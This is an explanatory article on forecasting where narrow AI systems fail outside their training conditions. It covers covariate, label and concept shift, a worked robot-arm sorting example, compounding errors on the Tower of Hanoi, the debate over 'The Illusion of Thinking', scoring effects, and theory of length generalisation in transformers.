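# Predicting where narrow AI systems fail outside their training conditions

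## What has to be predicted, and for which system

A narrow AI system performs one bounded task under a limited set of conditions, such as driving taxis in one city, forecasting the weather, or moving parts with a robot arm. Developers build it by fitting a statistical model to recorded examples, and it usually does well on new cases that resemble those examples. On less similar cases, its performance may hold, decline slowly or collapse. An abrupt failure is a large loss of performance caused by a small change in conditions. It is the most troublesome outcome because good results under nearly the same conditions give little warning of it. People try to predict such failures with simplified theories, experiments that deliberately change the conditions, statistical estimates, simulation, and monitoring of the system in service.

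### One arm at one table

One example is a robot arm that sorts parts at a factory bench, putting sound parts in one bin and defective ones in another. A camera photographs each part as it arrives. An operator taught the arm by steering it through several hundred examples, all at the same bench and under the same ceiling lamps. A neural network then learned to reproduce the operator's movements from the camera images. Researchers call this method imitation learning, and they call the learned rule for turning images into movements a policy.

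The arm's narrow domain is the task and conditions its makers had in mind, which here means sorting these parts at this kind of bench. Its training distribution is the mix of conditions in the recordings, weighted by how often each occurred, so it is mostly a grey table, lamplight and undamaged parts. New images from the same mix are in-distribution, and images from a different mix are out-of-distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal definition in which a distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs between training and test.

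The operating domain, by contrast, is the set of conditions in which the developer says people may use the system. For cars the usual term is "operational design domain". BSI, the British standards body, defines it in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, geography and time of day. In aviation, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the learned component, which needs a finer description so that engineers can select training data and check incoming data against it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, warn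 that "operational design domain" therefore means different things in the two industries.

A system's declared operating domain can be wider than its training data. Suppose the developer approves the arm for any indoor light between 200 and 1,000 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface), but every training recording was made under lamps at about 500. At 250 lux the arm is inside its operating domain and outside its training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain, but a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it, and the detector may never have learned that sign. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training.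 Using a system only where it is approved is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of failure.

### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Let x be the input, in this case the camera image, and y the correct answer, in this case the right bin. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed. The definitions below follow *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

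- **Covariate shift**: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. The factory fits warmer lamps. Every image turns yellower, but each part still belongs in the same bin.
- **Label shift**: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. A worn tool upstream raises the share of defective parts from one in fifty to one in five, and a defective part looks the way it always did.
- **Concept shift**: p(y | x) changes. The customer stops accepting scratched parts. The image of a scratched part is the same as last week, and the right bin is now the other one.

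Real events mix these. If someone knocks the camera sideways, the images change, and the same image may now require reaching to a different spot.

The distinction matters to a forecaster because the three leave different evidence. New lamps can be detected from the images alone, but detecting the customer's new rule requires correct answers collected after the rule changed. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" and vice versa while the pictures stay identical, so the inputs give no sign of the change. Without some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one, learning a robust classifier is impossible. Predicting failure requires such an assumption too. Anyone who forecasts how the arm will do next year has assumed something about what will change, and readers can reasonably ask what that assumption is.

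### Four things a prediction can state

"The robot arm will fail in the new building" is too vague to check. A usable forecast specifies which factor will cause failure, the value of that factor at which failure begins, how much performance will drop, or how often the system will fail in use. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

An experimenter has to change one thing at a time to identify which factor causes a failure. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, illustrate this with an earlier finding that robots struggle at new kitchen countertops. A new countertop looks different and may also be at a different height, and the finding did not show which difference caused the trouble. They therefore split the scene into factors such as lighting, table texture, camera position and distractors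 (irrelevant objects). *RoboSnap* (2026) tested a real robot under six changes, each applied alone, including a tablecloth, a moved camera and the room light switched off. The results depend on the particular robot, though. Jin et al. (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, found lighting the least harmful of the factors they tried, whereas a simulated benchmark cited by Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ranks it among the most harmful.

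Finding a threshold requires testing at increasing levels of change until the system fails. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, does this for position. It scattered objects over ranges of 10, 20 and 30 cm and estimated which camera displacements were compatible with success. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, turns the main camera by at most 7.5 degrees to either side and keeps ambient light between 0.70 and 1.30 times its normal level, so it can show that a camera shift reduces performance but can't show what happens at 20 degrees. The threshold must also be on a scale that reflects what the policy receives, which room light in lux may not. When Cowling cut the room light 11.5-fold, success barely changed, most likely because the cameras' automatic exposure brightened the images again.

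The size of the loss, which Xie and colleagues call the generalisation gap, is the success rate in the training environments minus the success rate after the shift. Measuring it takes repeated trials with known outcomes, and more of them than robot studies often run. If the arm truly succeeds 70% of the time, its score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points over ten trials and about 5 over a hundred. Cowling calculates that ten trials per condition would detect a fall from 70% to 40% with a probability of only about 0.12, so a finding of "no significant change" in a test of that size is almost no evidence that performance held up. Sometimes the correct answers are unavailable, and Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by what data exist from the new conditions: testing where there are labelled data, predicting performance where there are only unlabelled data, and studying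 the model's own properties where there are no new data.

How often the arm will fail in use depends on facts about the factory as well as facts about the arm. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum,

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition),

and a robot laboratory can measure only the second term. Say, with invented numbers, that the arm drops or misplaces 2% of parts under lamplight and 40% when low sun strikes the bench. If the sun does so for 1% of working time, the overall rate is 2.4%. If it does so for 20%, the rate is 9.6%, with no change in the arm. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose thousand pictures are nine-tenths cats reports 94% accuracy; one whose pictures are nine-tenths dogs reports 86%; at the approximate German ratio of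 three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly. They lacked the mix of conditions in service.

Researchers who build tests to provoke failures sometimes state the limits of their results. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how language-model agents use software tools, warns that its tests deliberately created the conditions in which faults should appear, and that its results identify mechanisms but do not estimate how common the faults are in production.

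### What a controlled model is for

A controlled model is a simplified theory or experiment that varies one factor and holds the others fixed. It can be a physical bench where only the lamp changes, or a few lines of algebra. For example, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) reason in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* about a cat-and-dog classifier whose training pictures all happen to have a red top-left pixel.

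A toy version for the arm shows the appeal. Suppose the network computes a score, s = a × shape + w × brightness + c, and sends a part to the defective bin when s is above zero. Because brightness never varied in training, the recordings fix only the sum of the last two terms, and the weight w could be almost anything as long as the constant c compensates. If a defective part scored m above zero and the brightness then changes by Δ, the score changes by w × Δ. The part goes to the wrong bin once a change in the harmful direction exceeds m / |w|. This calculation identifies the factor and the threshold before anyone has observed a failure. It also gives a reason why failure can be abrupt, since if most defective parts have about the same margin m, they all go wrong at nearly the same brightness.

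No real policy is this simple. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend solvable settings by comparing them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve completely and use to build intuition for messier cases. They add that every branch of physical science breaks down outside some regime, and that a good theory comes with its limits marked.

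Those boundaries are in doubt because the factors that the study held fixed may be the ones that change in use. In the toy model, the camera never moves, the lens stays clean and the customer never changes the rule. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms from the social sciences. A controlled experiment can have internal validity, meaning that the measured effect is causal, but lack external validity, meaning that the effect carries over to the case of interest. The paper discusses small stand-ins for very large models, and concludes that more experiments on a stand-in cannot settle whether its results transfer to the large model, which has to be tested directly. It also notes that a stand-in below some threshold cannot show behaviour that appears only above it, which is a problem for studying abrupt failures.

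There is evidence that researchers do hold the wrong things fixed. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that the most common shifts were changes in the relation between input and answer, while the machine-learning literature concentrates on changes in the inputs. Whether the same holds for cameras and robots is an open question. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a more mundane failure, in which a company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. It passed its tests on rendered images but failed badly in a real car.

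This justifies keeping two lists, though not giving up controlled models. One list holds everything the study kept constant, and the other holds everything that can vary inside the operating domain. Any item on both lists is an untested assumption.

### The order of work

Safety guidance already sets out some of the steps and their order. In its guidance on automated vehicles, the University of York asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the vehicle is safe within them, and make sure that it detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show safety may have to narrow the conditions. EASA also expects evidence of performance within the declared domain, from written requirements and robustness tests to monitoring in operation.

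For the arm, the forecaster first defines the domain by listing the parts, the tables and the light measured at the camera. The forecaster then looks for a mechanism that would explain why a change in brightness or table surface would mislead this policy, and writes down the prediction, with its factor, threshold, loss or frequency, before the tests that could refute it. Those tests use conditions that were not in the training data. The choice of design has to wait for the results, because a controller computed as if the fitted model were exact suits a different size of expected error than one built to tolerate a stated range of errors. In service, a monitor checks for the conditions forecast to be dangerous. Finally, someone compares the forecast with the service records, which provide the first evidence of whether the conditions in the factory were the ones on the list.

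## Why performance can drop suddenly outside the training data

In the toy model of the robot arm, a small change in brightness sent most defective parts to the wrong bin, because the network had put weight on something that never varied in its training recordings. Sudden drops have at least two other common sources. Small error rates can compound over a long task until almost every attempt contains an error. A harsh scoring rule or a faulty test item can make the score drop even when the system has changed very little. Feedback controllers can also become unstable once the error in their fitted model passes a certain size. A forecaster who misidentifies the source of a drop will extrapolate from the wrong curve.

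### A feature that never varied

Aaronson and colleagues reduce the problem to two binary features, x1 and x2. The correct answer always equals x1, and x2 is 0 in every training example. The rule "x1 XOR x2", which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, fits this data perfectly because it outputs x1 whenever x2 is 0. When x2 is 1, the rule outputs the opposite of x1, so accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. No number of extra training examples with x2 = 0 could have exposed the rule. Accuracy of 0% also suggests that the system has not merely lost the relevant information, since it would then guess and be right about half the time.

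How far can conditions move before the training data stop being evidence? The paper's measure is the weight ratio, ρ. Take any event with probability at least ε in use, and divide its probability in training by its probability in use. The weight ratio is the lowest value that this fraction can reach. If low sun strikes the arm's bench for 20% of working time but appears in only 2% of the recordings, ρ is at most 0.1 (for any ε up to 0.2). A rule that errs on a share ε of cases in use must then err on at least ρ × ε of training cases, so a large enough training set will catch it. The number of examples that suffices is

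m ≥ (C × d / (ε × ρ)) × log(1 / (δ × ε × ρ)),

where d is the VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible the class of rules is), δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, and C is a constant. A ratio of 0.1 therefore calls for about ten times the data, plus a little for the logarithm. A ratio of 0 gives no bound, and the XOR example has a ratio of 0. Even the tenfold figure assumes that some rule in the class makes no mistakes at all. In the paper's version for noisy labels the data requirement grows with 1/ρ², which makes it a hundredfold.

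This result alone doesn't explain why systems often cope with new conditions, which nearly always contain something the recordings lacked. Aaronson and colleagues explain these successes through sparse rules, which depend on at most k of the n available features. Let A be the set of features used by the true rule or the learned rule. If the joint distribution of the features in A is the same in training and in use, then with high probability every sparse rule that fits enough training data has an error of at most ε in use, however much the other features change. Not knowing in advance which features matter adds a term k log n to d in the sample bound. That term only doubles when n rises from a thousand to a million.

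A has to include the features that the learned rule uses. In the XOR example, the truth uses only x1, whose distribution never changed, and the damage comes from x2, which only the learned rule uses. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how parts should be sorted therefore can't apply the theorem without finding out what the network relies on. A table of a different colour is harmless if the network ignores the table's colour. If the network uses it, the guarantee no longer applies, but the network won't necessarily fail. Image networks also seldom depend on just a few pixels, since properties such as brightness are spread over all of them. An extension of the theorem handles this by replacing the small set of features with a small number of weighted sums of the inputs, and requires the two distributions to match along those sums.

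In practice, researchers know this problem as underspecification, which means that the training data and procedure support several different rules equally well. The standard reference is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues. They trained the same network on the same data several times, changing little more than the random seed that sets its starting weights. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as photographs of the retina from a type of camera absent from training. Developers therefore can't use ordinary test scores to tell which copy will perform better under such conditions.

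In a more recent example, Aaronson and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of 711 data columns the classifier could use, and many of the columns had no obvious bearing on income. With about 100 columns, it reached 87.5% accuracy on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it reached 87.6% in California and 77.3% in Texas. The Californian scores gave no sign that accuracy in Texas had fallen by nearly ten points. They describe the link between using fewer columns and doing better in Texas as an association, because they measured the shift in each column separately, while the theorem concerns all the relevant columns jointly. The loss also grew gradually as columns were added, so the experiment is better evidence of hidden dependence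 than of a sudden drop.

### Small errors over a long task

A system that has to get many steps right in a row can fail suddenly even when the task has no new features. The usual test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. Most recent experiments use large language models, which are not narrow systems, but the puzzle is a bounded task whose length an experimenter can set exactly.

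Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. It solves the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with 8 discs (255 moves), 36% with 10 (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 (4,095 moves). Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. Squaring lowers a rate near 1 only slightly but a rate near one half by much more, so success drops suddenly as discs are added. The drop looks steep partly because difficulty is measured in discs. Plotted against moves, the same success rates follow an ordinary exponential decline. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the number of moves for Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of n checkers swap ends of a row, as (n + 1)² − 1. At the same error rate, going from 8 to 12 checkers a side lowers success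 only from 92% to 85%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level s. If p is the accuracy per step, this happens after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. The success rate falls to 50% after 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy, and after 6,931 steps at 99.99%. These two accuracies are hard to tell apart in a short test, because over 100 steps the less accurate system makes no mistakes 90% of the time and the more accurate one 99%. A forecaster who measures per-step accuracy only roughly may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about how many steps the system can take before performance drops.

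The constant error rate is a simplifying assumption, and Sinha and colleagues found that it can fail. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total, so the models didn't need to plan. Almost all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted mistakes rose. Models that reason in writing before answering did not show this effect. A mistake by the robot arm could also make the next one more likely, because a slightly crooked grasp leaves the part at an angle that the recordings never covered.

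Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that a constant, independent error per step fits poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism (the part of the network that selects which earlier text to use) add up over the length of the task, and a wrong output appears when the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the plausible directions for an error. When q is 2 it simplifies to

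accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. It fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks and three models. One of the tasks was the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied in the prompt. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that too fell into line once the prompt forced the model to follow one procedure at every length.

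The table compares the two accounts. The last column uses the value of r that gives a 50% success rate at 693 moves, the same rate as the solver with 99.9% accuracy has at that length.

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 27% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% | 2% |

When noise accumulates, the solver almost always succeeds with 8 discs but fails nearly three times in four with 10. A tester who extrapolated from tests with up to 8 discs, assuming a constant error rate, would have predicted about 98% success with 10.

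The strongest evidence that accumulated error causes the collapse is that correcting errors at each step prevents it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which received only the information needed for that move. They sampled answers until one led every other by k votes, and discarded answers whose form suggested confused reasoning. If each sampled answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, voting picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k). With p = 0.99, the chance of solving a 20-disc puzzle, which takes over a million moves, would be about 34% for k = 3 and about 99% for k = 4. The system completed more than a million moves without an error. The experiment tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether it could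 find one, and the voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that the collapse reveals a limit on reasoning itself. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing (pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom) and Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks). They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended written reasoning, and also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), and a simulator checked every move.

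On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs in the Tower of Hanoi, 4 checkers a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and 3 pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Near the collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. When they were given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still collapsed at about the same size.

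Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. At about ten tokens a move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution fits within 64,000 tokens for 12 discs but not for 13, and some models stopped early with a note that this was to avoid a long answer. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the graders counted every answer as a failure. The Blocks World prompt demanded the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, though the grader accepted either. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

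The objection about River Crossing is correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) drops the cases with six or more pairs, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 discs. The Apple team has the stronger argument about output limits. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before 9 discs, far below the limit, and the revised paper reports that the first wrong move with 8 discs typically came around move 40 of 255. Running out of space can't cause an illegal move that early. The random sampling of words doesn't explain it either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at 8 discs with the randomness switched off. The programs for 15 discs show that the models had the method, but a model can write a program without carrying out the method itself.

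A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the results either. One error in every 40 moves would spoil more than half of attempts at the 5-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model could manage about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, some of the collapse came from unfamiliar inputs, as in the previous section's examples, rather than from compounding errors.

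*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the pressure on output length, the model broke down at around 8 discs. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. On solvable cases of River Crossing, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but did worst with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Each setting had only ten trials, so the success rates are rough, but the pattern rules out solution length as a general measure of difficulty.

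Reactions at the time claimed more than this evidence supported. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the results as a severe blow to such models, though it acknowledged that many people also fail at 8 discs. The collapse points are now out of date. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured more than 2,100 consecutive correct steps from GPT-5 and 432 from Claude 4 Sonnet on their running-total task. In the puzzle game "Baba Is You", the player changes the rules by moving words. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that each model solved 13 of the 14 levels tested, with one run each. Current models also routinely write and run code, so in practice they can solve a Tower of Hanoi of any ordinary size.

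Some recent models still fail to reject impossible problems, depending on what the question asks for. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems with loads or speeds set a known distance above or below the point of physical failure. Across the main set of problems and a second set closer to the limit, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams when the prompt asked for a full set of results, although it could calculate the limit precisely. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, on a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible one. A tester who used only the full question would have concluded that Opus 5 can't recognise an impossible load.

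### When the score makes the drop

Even when the test items are sound, an all-or-nothing score can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On arithmetic problems, the share of completely correct answers rose sharply at a certain model size, but scoring the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting showed steady improvement. The paper is about growth in the model, but the same arithmetic applies when the model's surroundings change. In a 12-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 4,095 moves, raising accuracy per move from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% raises the success rate from practically zero to 2% to 66%.

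Such drops are real. If a customer rejects any tray with a misplaced part, the share of perfect trays is the measure that matters to the factory. A finer score is useful because it starts to change earlier, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes Mamba models trained on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 8 discs and then tested on longer puzzles. At 12 discs, their accuracy per token was always at least 99.75%, but the share of fully correct solutions varied between random seeds. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.25%, a model would almost never get all 4,095 moves right. A model that does succeed must therefore have a much lower error rate or have its errors concentrated in a few attempts. Average accuracy per token doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't show the differences between seeds, which are another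 example of underspecification.

### Telling the sources apart

The easiest check is to rescore existing results. Suppose a robot arm fills trays of 50 parts, and after a move to another bench the share of perfect trays falls from 61% to 36%. If errors are independent, the share of parts placed correctly has fallen only from 99% to 98%. The tray score magnifies this small loss, and the investigation should focus on what caused the one extra error per hundred parts. Someone should also confirm that each failed item was possible, that the arm had time to finish, and that the grader applied the same standard as the instructions.

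To check whether errors compound, the tester records where the first error occurs and restarts the system from a correct state just before it. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the system would be as likely to handle the first ten parts without error in a tray of 50 as in a tray of 20, and restarting would not change the error rate. An error rate that climbs during a run and drops after a restart suggests that errors are accumulating. Logging each decision separately from the resulting state, as *LEAD* (2026) does for puzzle moves, helps because choosing the wrong bin and losing track of which bin is full need different fixes.

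When a policy depends on a feature that has changed, errors appear from the first part it handles. To check for this, the tester keeps the task short, changes one thing, such as the lamp, and then changes it back. If the errors come and go with the lamp and are mostly in one direction, the policy is using the light. Repetition and voting, which worked on the million-move puzzle, don't help here because every vote contains the same mistake. Another check, which doesn't require looking inside the network, is to retrain it with several random seeds. If the copies agree under the old lamp but disagree under the new one, the recordings didn't determine how the policy should treat light. Agreement under the new lamp is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same wrong rule.

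## Deriving the point of failure from a simplified model: transformers and input length

Theory has come closest to predicting failures in advance when the factor is input length. On some tasks, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can be right on every input at the length of its training examples but wrong on most inputs twice as long. On other tasks it stays right at several times the training length, which researchers call length generalisation. Since 2023 they have developed a criterion that separates the two groups using only a description of the task, so a forecaster can apply it before training a model.

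More training data of the same length can't determine how a transformer will handle longer inputs, because those inputs never appear in training (a weight ratio of 0 in the terms of Aaronson and colleagues). Many rules fit the training data, so a theory of length generalisation has to assume which one the network will learn. The usual assumption is that it learns the rule that is simplest for a transformer to compute.

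### How a transformer reads a longer input

A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position scores itself and each earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the information stored at those positions. This step is called attention. If all the scores are equal, attention returns an average over everything read so far, such as the share of letters that are a's. If one score is far above the rest, attention copies information from a single position.

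Attention doesn't depend on the order of the input, except that no position can use information from later ones, so developers usually add information about position. With absolute position encodings, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position. Many large language models instead use rotary encodings, which make each attention score depend on the distance between two positions. Some models have no position encodings.

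*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) points out that length generalisation is possible because a transformer can process inputs of any length with the same weights. A longer input is still a distribution shift. Some of its symbols lie further apart than any pair in training, and each symbol has a smaller share in any average. Replacing an "a" with another letter lowers the share of a's by 10 percentage points in a 10-letter input, but by only 0.1 in a 1,000-letter input. The number of layers stays the same, so the network can't take extra steps to process the longer input. Positions beyond the training length would also have untrained encodings, but experimenters usually prevent this by placing the short training examples at random offsets in a longer context. Any remaining failure comes from the rule the network has learned.

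### From a conjecture to a theorem

Zhou and colleagues measured simplicity with RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 to mirror the operations of a transformer, so it has no loops or branches. RASP-L also limits arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the input. A network that has learned position encodings for inputs of 20 symbols has no natural way to use them to find the middle of an input of 50.

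They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. Variety in the training data mattered when models were tested on counting from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100, but models trained on only one length did not generalise.

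Zhou and colleagues found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four tasks. The researchers found no short program for addition, parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s), or copying a string with repeated symbols, and transformers failed to generalise on any of these. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five symbols longer than in training.

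Many of these failures were already known, so a better test of the conjecture is whether it shows how to repair one. Ordinary addition is hard for a transformer because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit, and because matching up the digits of the two numbers takes arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the model write the answer backwards and put matching markers beside corresponding digits. Most models trained on numbers longer than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran the full length of the number. Models that used the markers but kept the usual digit order failed on these long carries, and recovered only when the training data contained many more of them.

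However, RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so people might fail to find a program only because they weren't ingenious enough. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) largely addressed this problem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by proving a theorem about an idealised form of training.

The theorem uses a single object, which Huang and colleagues call a Limit Transformer, to represent a series of transformers with longer and longer contexts. It accepts inputs of any length, and the version relevant here can use position in only two ways. Its position encodings repeat with a fixed period, so it can distinguish odd positions from even ones. It can also adjust attention scores according to the distance between two positions, but only up to a fixed distance, so it can find the previous letter but not the letter halfway back.

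The idealised training works as follows. For each context length n, take all the transformers that reproduce the target function on every input of length up to n/2. Give each one a complexity score R, which adds up its layers and attention heads, its numerical precision, the size of its weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position. Then choose a transformer T_n whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible:

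R(T_n) ≤ inf R(T) + 1/n.

The theorem states that a Limit Transformer of this restricted kind can compute the function if and only if two conditions hold. The scores of the chosen transformers must stay below some fixed bound, and there must be some N0 such that every transformer chosen for a context length n greater than N0 is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it was fitted to.

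In outline, the first condition implies the second because the chosen transformers can implement only finitely many different algorithms if complexity stays bounded. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the procedure discards it once the training lengths include that input. After finitely many such steps, only correct algorithms remain.

### Majority, parity and the latest reading

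Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, to find out which functions a Limit Transformer can compute. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions at which some condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". These operations suit attention, which computes averages easily. Huang and colleagues proved that every C-RASP program has an equivalent Limit Transformer, so the idealised training must succeed on any task that has a C-RASP program.

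Majority asks whether a string has more a's than b's, and the whole program is

#[a] > #[b].

The same two counts and one comparison work for 10 letters or 10,000.

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of a's in a string is even. A C-RASP program can count the a's, but it has no operation for the remainder after dividing by two. It could check whether the count equals 0, 2, or 4, but longer strings would need a longer list of checks. Nesting the counts doesn't help, because on a string made only of a's, each count eventually either stops growing or grows at a steady rate. Every comparison therefore settles on one answer, while parity keeps alternating as the string gets longer. Position encodings solve this special case, because the number of a's is even exactly when the last position is even. But Huang and colleagues proved that for strings that mix a's and b's, C-RASP can't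 express parity even with the periodic and local position information.

Some tasks that look even easier are also outside C-RASP. Suppose the sorting arm's controller is a transformer that reads a log of sensor messages and must report whether a bin is open or shut. Readings may repeat, and unrelated messages come between them. The answer is the latest reading, but it may be any distance back, and you can't tell from the totals of "open" and "shut" which came last. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program solves this kind of task.

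The argument for copying and addition concerns how much information must pass between the two halves of an input. In a restricted Limit Transformer, all the information about the first half that is needed to process the second fits into a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of each half. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but an arbitrary string of 1,000 a's and b's takes 1,000 bits, so no fixed number of counts can store it. A transformer that copies arbitrary strings must therefore become more complex as the strings get longer.

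A C-RASP program for a task guarantees success under idealised training. The lack of one doesn't prove that a real transformer will fail, so the prediction of failure is based on experiments.

### Testing the criterion

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. They trained on inputs of at most 50 symbols and tested generalisation on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if the output was right at every step. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Of the 17 languages, the transformers generalised only on the 13 with C-RASP programs.

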